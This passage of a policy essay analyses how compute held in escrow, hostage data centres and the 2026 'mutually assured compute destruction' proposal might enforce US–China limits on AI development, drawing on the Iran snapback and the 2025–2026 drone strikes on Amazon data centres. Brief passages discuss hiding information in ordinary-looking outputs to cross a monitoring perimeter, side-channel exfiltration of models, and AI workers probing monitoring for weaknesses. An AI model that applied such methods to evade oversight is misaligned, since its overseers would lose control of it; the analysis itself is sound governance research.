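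A host that cut off access would hurt the user most if the user had no other source of compute. Tan reports an argument that the United States should not restrict Chinese access too early, because it could use this threat only once and would push China to make more of its own chips. A state that had put compute in escrow would likewise have a reason to build up a reserve at home.

A user that forfeited its chips would also keep whatever it had already made with them. INF Tech can presumably copy a finished model to China, and a state could do the same before breaking an agreement. Harack and colleagues propose surrounding the neutral data centre with a digital perimeter that records or encrypts everything crossing it. They accept that a determined user might still hide information in ordinary-looking outputs. Making sure that no model leaves with the results gets harder as a state is allowed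 to use its chips more freely for business.

### Escrow for a promise of restraint

Patell and Guest want to use escrow to back a US promise of restraint towards rivals rather than a limit on AI development. If rivals doubted the promise, one of them might attack before the United States had built AI powerful enough to dominate them.

In an ordinary escrow, a third party holds money or property and returns it once the owner has met its obligations. This works badly for a promise with no end date, because the United States could wait until it got its deposit back and then attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest that the United States deposit compute by housing a large number of chips in a jurisdiction over which it has little control. It could keep using them remotely as long as it kept its promise. If it broke the promise, the host could seize or destroy them.

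Another possibility is to return the deposit a fixed time after the United States reaches some level of AI capability. This would give rivals a few years of relative safety to catch up or negotiate a lasting settlement.

### The signalling game

Patell and Guest test these ideas with a three-step game. The United States government may be restrained or aggressive, and its rival does not know which. First, the United States sends a signal of restraint. The rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If it does not, the United States gains overwhelming power and decides whether to exploit it.

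Suppose the war would cost each side 50, and exploiting its power would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would spend up to 50 on a signal that prevented the war. An aggressive one would spend up to 150, since peace would save it 50 now and let it take 100 later. The aggressive government would therefore match any sum the restrained one would spend, so the rival can't use sunk costs to tell which kind of government it faces. Spreading the payments over many years makes no difference if the government has to make them however it behaves.

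Now suppose the United States is penalized only if it exploits its power. An aggressive government would get 100 minus the penalty by exploiting it and 0 by holding back, so it holds back if the penalty is at least 100. Both kinds of government will promise restraint, and the rival still cannot tell them apart, but it no longer needs to because neither would exploit its power. The same condition applies to a deposit in escrow.

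The game assumes that a violator always forfeits its deposit and, at first, that the government's character stays the same. But elections change governments, and power may change the people who hold it. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. If the rival would lose 1,000 under domination by the United States and 200 in a preventive war, it should tolerate at most a 20 per cent chance that a restrained government will turn aggressive and exploit its power. A deposit already large enough to stop an aggressive government would still work after such a change, but it could fail if later leaders valued dominance more than expected when the deposit was set.

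The same arithmetic makes the task look less hopeless if the rival doubts that AI can give anyone such dominance, or that the United States will get there first. If the rival puts the overall danger at 30 per cent, a deposit would only have to bring that estimate below 20 per cent to make waiting the better choice. Patell and Guest therefore think restraint is much easier to demonstrate to an uncertain rival than to one convinced that it faces domination.

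### The power shift problem

The parties set the deposit before anyone knows how much power AI will bring. As before, when p × q is 0.4, a gain from breach of 100 requires a hostage worth 250. If AI progress raises the gain to 400 and p × q doesn't change, the required hostage grows to 400 / 0.4 = 1,000. A giver that had posted only 250 would expect to gain 400 and lose 100 by breaking its promise.

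Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, and it may be worse than these figures indicate. If AI made the country so rich that it valued the chips at only 125 instead of 250, it would need to post eight times as many. The country might also hide its breach better, or frighten the holder into doing nothing. If that lowered p × q to 0.2, the hostage would have to be worth 2,000.

There is some evidence that power makes promises of restraint harder to believe. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro asked Americans about an imaginary dispute in which China made demands of the United States. When the researchers described China as more powerful, participants found its threats more credible but had less faith that it would hold back if the United States complied. A history of restraint made China's assurances more believable, but a state that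 acquires unprecedented power will have no history of restraint with that much power.

Patell and Guest suggest, as one remedy, increasing the deposit as the American economy grows. As with Gerber and Wichardt's repeated deposits, each increase would have to come before the gain from breach exceeded the existing deposit, and the United States could refuse to add more. A refusal would at least warn its rivals, but the warning would be useful only if they could still respond.

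If the deposit were set as a share of all the compute a state owns, such as 25 per cent, it would grow automatically as the state acquired more chips. Chips lose value as better ones replace them, but they could gain value if AI made each one more productive. A deposit of compute would probably keep pace with what the state could gain by breaking the agreement better than cash would, but it might still fall behind.

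Patell and Guest also suggest depositing things that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. Economic growth cannot produce a second original of the Declaration of Independence, so the document's value should not collapse as the country gets richer. But when the gain from breaking the agreement rises fourfold, there is no reason to expect the document's value to rise as much. A government tempted by permanent dominance might decide to accept a copy, or expect to get the original back afterwards.

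An AI model might be a better match, since its value depends on the same progress that creates the danger. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, consider a rule under which chips would refuse to run a new model until its developer had shared it with certain other countries. They think this would be hard to build without a trusted third party acting like an escrow provider. If that party instead kept the model secret and released it to rivals only after a breach, the violator would lose much of its lead. However, the third party's copy would be one of the most attractive targets for theft in the world.

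### Taking the deposit back by force

A country strong enough to dominate its rivals may also be strong enough to seize computing power held in escrow. The most suitable hosts are small neutral states, which could hardly defend a data centre against the United States or China.

Patell and Guest reply that the holder could destroy the deposit as soon as it saw the attack on a rival begin, so the aggressor would have to strike its rival and the escrow at the same time. The host would only need to wipe the chips before the attackers controlled them, even if it could not repel the attack. Spreading the chips across several countries would help, because an attack on one site would alert the others. A cyberattack that disabled the wiping system first would defeat the plan, and an aggressor with very capable AI might be able to carry one out.

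Giving the host the power to destroy the deposit quickly also increases the risk of expropriation. The host could threaten to destroy it in an unrelated dispute, or destroy it by mistake. Requiring a second key, held by an institution outside the host country, would reduce this risk but slow the response to a real attack.

### Inspectors who live on site

Inspectors from both sides could live at the neutral data centre. Harack and colleagues consider something similar for the hardest disputes, where software cannot determine whether a state has complied. A human assessor would examine the secret data and report only yes or no. In the most extreme version, the assessor would then live and work in isolation for years to protect what they had learned. Harack and colleagues regard this as unworkable in most cases, but possibly worth the discomfort if the agreement would otherwise collapse.

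Resident inspectors are proposed with secrecy in mind, but they would also be a kind of tripwire. Anyone storming the building, whether the host or one of the parties, would have to kill, capture or expel citizens of the other side. Their government would then find it harder to treat the raid as a commercial dispute. Evidence from garrisons suggests this would raise the chance of a response only modestly, and attackers could order their troops to take the inspectors alive, as Argentina did with the British marines in the Falklands.

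Resident inspectors would be more useful if they could act themselves. A small garrison cannot stop an attack, but an inspector with access to the wiping system could destroy the chips before the attackers reached them. Even without that power, resident inspectors would notice a missing rack or a new cable sooner than inspectors who visited twice a year, and expelling the residents would be a clear warning.

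A government would also hesitate to bomb a data centre with its own staff inside, so forfeiture would have to be electronic. A party planning a breach could call its staff home first, as with Smail's volunteers. Inspectors in a neutral country, however many, would not be a tripwire against a secret training run in Nevada or Inner Mongolia, because the cheating party would not need to go near them.

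### Automatic degradation

Every version of escrow so far depends on a holder that is willing to act. Patell and Guest consider replacing the holder's decision with "automatic degradation", a mechanism that would lock or damage important American assets, such as AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure, if there were convincing evidence that the United States had launched a first strike. Their simplest example is a switch that cuts the power to crucial military data centres. The parties could agree in advance whether to lock the assets temporarily or ruin them permanently.

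If the system worked, q would be close to one, because no frightened or undecided official could block it. But its sensors would have to be extremely reliable. A rival could fake the signs of an American attack to shut down American defences, and the United States could try to hide the signs of a real one. The larger the penalty, the more certain the United States would want to be that nobody could trigger it falsely.

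The United States could also build new AI systems without the switch. Patell and Guest suggest that building such systems could trigger the penalty, but rivals would need to be able to detect them. Patell and Guest present all this as speculation and think it very unlikely that the United States would now agree to give up so much of its sovereignty. Under the 2026 proposal for mutually assured compute destruction, a rival could halt chips by sending a signal, so people would still make the decision.

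### Iran and the snapback of 2025

The closest governments have come to using an automatic penalty is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the United Nations Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council that another was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The sanctions would then return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted.

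Russia or China could normally have vetoed new sanctions on Iran. Under the snapback, the Council had to pass a resolution to prevent sanctions, so the countries that wanted them could veto that resolution instead. This avoided the quarrel over vetoes that had divided Baruch and the Soviet Union in 1946.

France, Germany and Britain started the process on 28 August 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*, they called Iran's violations "clear and deliberate" and offered to use the 30 days to negotiate an extension. They wanted Iran to cooperate with nuclear inspectors, account for its enriched uranium and resume talks with the United States. Iran signed an agreement with the inspectors on 9 September, but the Europeans did not think Iran had done enough.

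The resolution to continue sanctions relief failed on 19 September with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay and lost by the same margin. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

The legal mechanism worked as designed, although it was less automatic than its name suggests. France's representative said that Iran had stopped keeping its commitments in 2019, yet the Europeans waited six years to act. By then they were about to lose the option, because the deal's terms were due to expire on 18 October 2025. An expiry date gives the holder of a penalty a reason to use it before it lapses, even if more time might produce a better settlement.

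Enforcement went much worse. Russia's representative said that there had been no snapback and would be none, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), the sanctions committee held no meetings between September 2025 and June 2026, and China and Russia apparently blocked an update to its sanctions list and the appointment of eight experts to monitor compliance. In September 2026 they vetoed an extension of the expert panel's mandate that 11 of the Council's 15 members had voted for, as reported in Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The United States has accused Russia of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in breach of the restored sanctions, according to VOA, a broadcaster funded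 by the US government.

The penalty also did not bring Iran back into compliance. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that Iran signed its agreement with the inspectors while the sanctions were still only a threat, and moved to suspend it once they returned. In September 2026 Britain's ambassador told the Council that Iran had not let inspectors into its nuclear sites since June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked some of them (The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026)). Those attacks, and the war that began in February 2026, make it impossible to say what sanctions alone would have achieved.

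The snapback also punished only one side. The United States had left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions without facing an automatic penalty. Iran, Russia and China blamed this withdrawal for the crisis. In an AI agreement, deposits from both sides would at least avoid that imbalance.

A switch that cut off a data centre's power would not depend on Russia or China for enforcement. But the Iranian process gave everyone 30 days to negotiate or correct a mistake, while a switch would act immediately unless its designers built in a delay. A government that had just gained overwhelming power could use a 30-day delay to disable the switch.

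## Foreign-owned factories and data centres in war, 2025 and 2026

A state that keeps valuable property abroad could lose it to an attacker that has signed no agreement. In August 2025 Russian missiles hit an American-owned electronics factory in Ukraine, and in March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three of Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. The owners had not pledged this property to back a promise, and the attackers were not enforcing one. But the attacks give some idea of how easily an attacker can wreck such property and whether the owner's government will fight over it.

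### American business as a guarantee for Ukraine

In March 2025 Britain and France wanted to send peacekeepers to Ukraine after a ceasefire, but US vice president JD Vance told Fox News that the best way to stop Russia from invading again was "to give Americans economic upside in the future of Ukraine" (MPR News, 2025). He thought this would work much better than 20,000 foreign troops. President Trump had also said that the presence of American companies would keep Ukraine safe, according to dev.ua's *And this is also a target for the Russians*.

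The United States and Ukraine signed a minerals agreement on 30 April 2025. It set up a joint investment fund and gave the United States preferential access to new Ukrainian minerals deals. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said it would show Russia that there was "no daylight" between American and Ukrainian goals (AAP's *Ukraine minerals deal is a signal to Russia*). Michigan Public (2025) describes the deal as a tacit security guarantee, but Crebo-Rediker of the Council on Foreign Relations points out that it contains no explicit guarantee, although Kyiv had made getting one a priority.

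Vance's argument applies tripwire theory to mineral mines instead of soldiers. But most of the mines did not exist yet, so for some years a Russian advance would cost Americans only profits they hoped to make. American companies had also owned factories in Ukraine long before 2022, and Russia invaded anyway. Supporters of the deal could answer that the US government is a partner in the new fund, so it has a more direct interest in the fund than in a private company's factory.

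### The strike on the Flex plant

In 2012 Flex, a large American electronics manufacturer, opened a factory in Mukachevo, Ukraine, about 50 kilometres from the Hungarian border. It employed more than 2,600 people. Early on 21 August 2025, six days after Presidents Trump and Putin met in Alaska, two missiles hit the factory, which was still burning the next day. Hundreds of night-shift workers had gone to its bomb shelters, and nobody died. The Kyiv Independent's *'A deliberate strike'* (2025) reports that the attack injured at least 23 people and was the first on Mukachevo in the full-scale war. It also reports that Russia launched 574 drones and decoys and 40 missiles at Ukraine that night.

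President Zelensky called the strike on the Mukachevo factory a deliberate attack on American property. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, thought Russia wanted to scare off Western investors, according to Euromaidan Press' *Two days of fire in Mukachevo, 21 wounded* (2025). If so, Russia attacked the factory because its owner was American, much as the Belgian peacekeepers in Rwanda were attacked because of their nationality.

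Russia may also have had a military motive. In a statement reprinted in EMSNow's *Russian Missile Strike on Ukraine Hits Flex Facility* (2025), Flex said that the factory made only consumer products and had never done military work. But the Polish research institute OSW (2025) lists microelectronics for Ukrainian drones among the factory's products. Russian planners who believed this might have bombed the factory whoever owned it. Even so, American ownership would have failed to deter them, which would count against Vance's argument.

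Andy Hunder, who heads the American Chamber of Commerce in Ukraine, wanted the White House to treat the strike as an attack on American business, UNITED24 Media reports. Trump said the next day that he was not happy about it and would decide within two weeks whether to impose sanctions. The United States did not retaliate militarily. In October it sanctioned Russia's two largest oil companies, citing Russia's lack of interest in peace rather than the strike on the factory. NV's *U.S. electronics plant in Zakarpattia plans to resume work* (2025) reports that Flex moved staff into temporary premises within a day and planned to repair the building.

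The factory accounted for about 1 per cent of Flex's business, so even its owner could absorb the loss, and the US government lost almost nothing. Vance was also talking about a new invasion after a ceasefire, which would be a much bigger decision for Russia than aiming two more missiles in a war already under way. The strike is therefore weak evidence about whether a large American stake would deter an attack in peacetime, though it is better evidence that attackers don't automatically avoid American property.

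### The drones that hit Amazon

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, said that "objects" had struck one of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and caused a fire. According to The Stack, AWS took nearly 36 hours to attribute the damage to drones. Drones had hit two data centres in the UAE directly, and another had landed near one in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, flooding from fire suppression systems.

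*Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) describes AWS's security measures as guards, fences, cameras and alarms, which can keep out burglars but not drones. An attacker does not need to hit the chips, because a cluster stops working without its transformers, generators or cooling (Brookings, *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, 2026).

AWS groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three separate zones within 100 kilometres of each other. If one zone fails, the others can take over. This backup protects customers against a fire or a cut cable, but the drones damaged several sites at once. Banking, payment, taxi and food delivery services went down. Two days after the strikes, Chan described the disruption as local and limited. By April, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) described it as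 severe and said it had spread beyond the region.

Iranian state media said the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. The claim is hard to dismiss entirely. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, though the military has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its work. Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley observes that one data centre can hold both military and commercial data, and that nobody can tell from outside whether it does. Neutral data centres would probably have to exclude military work, and let outsiders check this, to avoid giving an attacker the same excuse.

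### Six months offline

AWS's service in Bahrain failed again in late March after more drone attacks. On 30 April the company said repairs in both countries would take several more months. On 21 July, after Trump had declared a ceasefire with Iran over, the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. CNBC could not confirm this at the time (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). Satellite images have since shown extensive damage to an Amazon site there.

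On 15 September AWS gave up on recovering data stored only in one of its three UAE zones. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, adds that the whole Bahrain region was effectively offline. AWS was replacing the damaged equipment and promised an update in the coming months. The outage had lasted more than half a year, started by a few cheap drones and prolonged by later attacks.

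Drone strikes are poorly suited to proposals that would punish a breach in small steps, because the attacker cannot control the damage from fires and sprinklers once a drone has hit the building. A strike meant only to cut a data centre's power for a week could also destroy the chips. Switching off the chips electronically would be much easier to limit and reverse.

The strikes damaged Amazon's buildings more than its business. Amazon waived its March charges in the two regions at an estimated cost of $150 million, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Stuck With Months of Repairs After Drone Strikes On Data Centers*. AWS took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $14 billion a month, so the waiver was about 1 per cent of one month's revenue. Rebuilding will cost more than the waiver, but Amazon planned to invest $220 billion in 2026. Most affected customers had restored their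 services elsewhere from backups.

Losing a few ordinary data centres in this way would do a state little harm, but losing a cluster built to train the most advanced models would do far more, because such a cluster concentrates a great deal of scarce computing power in one place and has no backup. The Gulf strikes did not test that case. They are also weak evidence of how easily anyone could hit a well-defended site in Nevada or Inner Mongolia, because they took place in small countries close to Iran.

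### Whether the losses compelled a response

The United States was already bombing Iran when the first drones hit Amazon's data centres, so the centres could not work as a tripwire. Iran risked heavier bombing at most. American bases in the Gulf states had not protected those states either.

The United States responded in kind by attacking an Iranian data centre, according to Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report. Because so much else was happening, it is impossible to tell whether Amazon's losses made the American campaign any larger. In July, US commanders said they were striking Iran to protect commercial shipping.

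Iran tried to restrain the United States by threatening American data centres. Early in the war it published a list of 29 technology sites that it planned to strike, including some belonging to Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and it issued further threats in April, but the United States resumed its attacks in July. According to *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the IRGC then described its missile strike on Amazon as a reprisal for the American bombing of a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin. Iran had shown that it would carry out its threat, so q was high. The threat failed because a private company's buildings were worth little to the US government compared with its aims in the war. As at Kaesong, most of the loss fell on the company rather than on the government that made the decisions.

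### New plans for the Gulf

The attacks have changed the design of the largest AI project in the region. The UAE had planned to work with American companies to build a single campus in Abu Dhabi, covering 26 square kilometres and with 5 gigawatts of capacity. In April Iran's armed forces threatened the first phase, Stargate UAE, in a video that included a map of the site. The site was near an air base that American troops used.

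Officials now expect to spread most of the project across the country, according to Reuters' sources in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). They are considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, missile interceptors and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company in charge, says work is going ahead as planned. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported in December that the company had finished the first two buildings, with a capacity of 200 megawatts. OpenAI signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi in November, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026).

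The effect on Saudi Arabia is harder to see. The kingdom has set aside a large share of its roughly $1 trillion sovereign wealth fund for AI, and the Gulf governments are still enthusiastic. But some insurers now refuse to cover data centres against certain risks, and an insurance broker told CNN that some clients were hesitating to build. Foreign companies may demand better protection or a larger share of the profits before they commit.

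### When an outsider destroys the hostage

Suppose two states have agreed a limit on AI training and one has placed chips in a third country as a hostage. Let t be the chance that an outsider destroys the chips before the holder can act, whether or not the giver has kept its word. The holder can only take what the outsider has left, so the promise holds if

(1 − t) × p × q × H ≥ G.

If t is 20 per cent, the hostage in the earlier example must be worth 312.5 instead of 250. The giver should also expect to lose 62.5 of this to the outsider even if it never cheats, so it will join only if the agreement is worth more than 62.5 to it.

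Once the hostage is gone, nothing restrains the giver until it provides another. An AI agreement could require a replacement, as Rome's treaty with the Aetolians did. Amazon's experience suggests that replacing a data centre might take a year or more, and a giver that regretted the agreement could take longer.

A country that the agreement left out might attack the chips to make the agreement fail. The holder could also disguise expropriation by sabotaging the chips and blaming someone else. Iran announced its strikes on Amazon, but after a cyberattack the giver might not know whom to blame. Splitting the chips between several sites would help only if the sites were far apart, since Iran hit data centres in two countries on the same day.

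The obvious remedy is to protect the chips with interceptors, concrete and mountains, as the UAE plans to do. This lowers t, but it also makes the chips harder for the holder to bomb. Under MAIM, a government could also claim to be fortifying its chips only against terrorists or Iran. These defences don't stop a holder that can switch the chips off from inside the building, so electronic forfeiture becomes more attractive than threatening an attack as outsiders become more dangerous.

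### The host's leverage

Brookings warns that a host government may gain leverage over American decisions if enough of the American AI industry depends on data centres there, and could use it in a diplomatic dispute. Local law may let the host demand data from the owner or make it change how the data centre operates. Moving is slow and expensive, which creates what economists call an obsolescing bargain. The owner can choose among competing countries before construction, but afterwards the host can ask for new concessions worth up to the cost of moving.

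Large American data centres abroad could also draw the United States into defending the countries that host them. Brookings compares this to dependence on Taiwan's chip factories, though it says AI data centres are unlikely to become as concentrated. Some hosts would welcome such a commitment, which is close to what Vance promised Ukraine. But no agreement with the host can guarantee that a third country won't attack the buildings.

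The foreign owner has leverage too. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* argues that most host countries supply only land and electricity, while foreign companies keep control of the chips and models and could withdraw them. The UAE had to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres to get Nvidia's chips. Since chips become outdated within a few years, a host that seized a data centre would soon need new ones from the suppliers whose property it had taken. By the same calculation as for Kaesong, a host that expects many more years of income and new chips has good reason to leave the data centre alone.

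A neutral host in an AI agreement would be harder to restrain in this way. If both rivals kept chips in its territory, neither could punish it for siding with the other without putting its own chips at risk. France and the UAE have a more balanced arrangement. The UAE is to have a one-gigawatt data centre in France, and each country can keep sensitive data in the other. If either abused its position as host, the other could retaliate, although a data centre in France is worth far more than a few servers in Abu Dhabi.

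## The 2026 proposal for mutually assured compute destruction

Mutually Assured Compute Destruction (MACD), a proposal from July 2026, would have the United States and China deliberately build data centres within each other's reach. Each country could then halt or wreck the chips that the other had added since the two agreed to slow AI development. Iran could hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf because they happened to be within range of Iran's drones.

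Mutually assured compute destruction (MACD) is part of Plan A, the course of action that *AI 2040* recommends. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wrote *AI 2040* as a year-by-year scenario but calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down until the world is ready.

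Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, explained MACD at length in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded that month, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The authors give anything like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

### The deal that MACD would protect

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, outlines the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Very few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them, so the two governments could order them to supply only licensed customers and send inspectors to check. The governments would also trace the chips already in use and move them into data centres that the other side could audit. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that the rules target specialised processors such as Nvidia's H100, not phones or laptops.

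According to *Executive summary*, a reader's outline of the plan, both countries would declare their chips and pause new training while they negotiated. Training would then resume at a slower pace, and companies would have to publish their methods. In the mid-2030s the two governments would pause training again, once AI systems were about as capable as the best human experts. Those systems would spend the following years working out how to make superintelligence safe.

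The two countries would keep building data centres while the deal lasted. Kokotajlo argues that plentiful compute lets developers use methods that are safer but less efficient, such as models that reason in readable text. Governments can also reverse progress that comes from extra chips, by destroying the chips, but not progress that comes from new algorithms. However, if the deal collapsed with the chips still running, the race would resume at a much faster pace than before.

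### Two ways to stop the other side's chips

MACD would apply only to data centres built after the deal. Kokotajlo describes two ways for a rival to reach them and recommends using both.

One is a switch inside the chips. American chips would need a regular code from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a research organisation broadly sympathetic to the plan, calls these codes encrypted "continue" messages. In a simple version, China would give each message an expiry date and sign it with a secret key, so the United States could not write the messages itself. An American chip would check the signature and shut down if no new message arrived before the last one expired.

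The other is location. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal collapsed, Chinese troops could move in to seize the American sites. Kokotajlo presumes the staff would destroy their chips first to keep them out of Chinese hands, and that the same would happen in Canada. By contrast, he says, China could destroy data centres in northern Virginia, just outside Washington, only with missiles and at the risk of a world war. An owner has little hope of defending a data centre on its rival's border, so it has less reason to fight for one.

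In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls MACD a version of MAIM. But under MAIM a state has to find its own way to attack data centres on its rival's soil, whereas under MACD each owner would build the means of attack into its own data centres.

The American and Chinese governments would each decide for themselves when to act, and would have to assume the other would respond in kind. Each would keep a reserve in "cold storage", which MACD would not threaten. According to Forethought, these reserves would match what countries had before the deal, with 80 per cent of the total in the United States, 8 per cent in China and 12 per cent elsewhere.

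Forethought says nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, while Kokotajlo says only the new ones would be. This difference shrinks as compute grows, because after a hundredfold increase 99 per cent of capacity would be new.

### What a breach would leave each side

Suppose each side has 10 units of compute at signing and 100 five years later, so 90 units are exposed. One side then breaks the deal by letting its AI systems improve themselves. Suppose they would need 12 months to reach superintelligence with 10 units. Forethought reports an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes this process about five times faster, so with 100 units it would take about 2.4 months.

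According to Alexander, the plan's authors expect to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If the side that breaks the deal has 100 units and has hidden the other 1.5 per cent, it keeps 1.5 units that nobody can switch off.

| What happens after the breach | Cheat's compute | Rival's compute | Cheat's time to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side destroys anything | 100 | 100 | 2.4 months |
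| Each side destroys the other's additions | 10 | 10 | 12 months |
| The same, but the cheat has a hidden stock | 11.5 | 10 | about 11 months |
| The cheat saves its own additions and destroys its rival's | 100 | 10 | 2.4 months |

Destruction gives everyone most of a year to react or negotiate. The cheating government also loses 90 units, which is a heavy penalty if it was using them to run its economy. As with chips held in neutral territory, a government that cares mainly about its lead would mind the loss less.

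The hidden stock matters much more after the destruction than before it. An extra 1.5 units is negligible while both sides have 100 running, but it gives a 15 per cent advantage once both are back to 10. If compute had grown a hundredfold, to 1,000 units, a hidden 1.5 per cent would be 15 units, more than the whole reserve.

This assumes that a cheat could keep diverting the same share of new chips. If it hid 1.5 per cent of its original 10 units but no new chips, it would have 0.15 units and almost no advantage, however much the total grew. Inspecting chip factories may therefore matter more to MACD than finding every old chip.

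Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered a case in which the Chinese Communist Party runs a secret project on smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station. Alexander says they calculate that a project using the untraced 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to start a rapid cycle of self-improvement. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks so few chips could produce superintelligence in two years should expect the large, open projects to do so within months. That is a good answer while the open projects are running, but MACD would shut down most of them and not the secret one.

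### The dry tinder objection

Forethought compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with dry tinder. The fire represents an intelligence explosion, the very rapid progress that might follow once AI systems do AI research without people. The tinder represents the compute that both countries would build during the slowdown.

My example's tenfold growth is modest next to the plan's.

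Forethought estimates that total compute would rise about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, it would run 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

Unused software would also pile up. Companies would publish new algorithms, and a consortium of governments would ban the ones it judged too dangerous, so a cheater could adopt all the banned ones at once. More companies and countries would also have enough compute to start an intelligence explosion, and each might be tempted to go first for fear that another would.

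How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the deal. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is 99 per cent likely to kill everyone has little to lose if it happens faster. But someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent, because a shortage of compute would keep progress gradual, could reasonably fear that Plan A would cause an intelligence explosion that would not otherwise happen.

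MACD is meant to destroy accumulated compute before anyone can use it to fuel rapid AI progress. Based on Forethought's growth figures, the reserves in cold storage would be about 1 per cent of the world's compute by 2033 and 0.01 per cent by 2040. Destroying the rest would therefore undo nearly all the growth in hardware, but not the research published in the meantime.

### Acting before the breach succeeds

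If an intelligence explosion takes two weeks, a holder that needs several days to notice it and several more to respond may be too late. Kokotajlo proposes that the data centres' research logs be published online in real time, where foreign governments, academics and rival companies could read them. He thinks this would work much better than auditors who visit once a month. Forethought doubts that monitoring would be reliable against a state trying to defeat it, especially one with millions of expert-level AI workers to look for weaknesses. It suggests that AI systems everywhere should have safeguards against looking for such weaknesses.

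A cheat might also copy its new models to a safe place before its data centres were destroyed. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* describes defences for a guarded data centre that would limit secret transmissions to a few kilobits per second. Such defences could stop a cheat from smuggling out its models, but probably not its ideas. At 5 kilobits per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 50 years to leak, while a one-megabyte description of a better training method would take less than half an hour.

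The "continue" messages also have a timing problem. If each one keeps the chips running for a week, a country that cheats could carry on for up to a week after its rival stops sending them. That delay hardly matters if cheating takes a year to succeed, but it matters a great deal if it takes two weeks, as it might in 2033. By 2040 the messages might have to arrive every hour, and a cut cable or a faulty server could then halt much of a country's economy.

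### Whether a government would go through with it

Forethought's greatest worry is that the holder could destroy the cheat's chips but would choose not to. The cheat would respond by destroying the holder's own chips, so the fear of retaliation that discourages a nuclear attack would here discourage the holder from punishing a breach.

The holder would also have to destroy the cheat's factories and robots, which could quickly make new chips. Plan A therefore puts these in special economic zones that the rival could destroy as well. Forethought concludes that carrying out MACD would mean losing most of the physical economy. In the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and the government pays everyone a dividend pegged to compute, so a president who triggered MACD would cut the income of almost every voter.

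A rough calculation shows how this could weaken the threat over time. Suppose China would lose 100 by giving up its additions, and 1,000 if an American intelligence explosion ended badly for it. If destroying the American chips would remove that danger, China should destroy them once it puts the chance of a bad ending above 10 per cent. If its economy later depends so heavily on AI that giving up its additions would mean losing 500, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. If, in addition, destruction would only halve the danger because the Americans had already saved their best ideas, China should never act.

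Kokotajlo accepts that the losses would be enormous, and thinks they should be, so that a government would choose destruction only as a last resort against something even worse. He describes a case in which a new American president allows self-improving AI after some real progress on safety, and other countries are worried, but not enough to wreck their own economies. Those countries would have to hope for the best. He still prefers this to the present race, because the world would have had several more years to prepare and because the other countries' inaction would mean they thought the risk was fairly low.

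That last inference is doubtful. In the calculation above, China would tolerate a 49 per cent chance of disaster only because it would now lose so much by preventing it.

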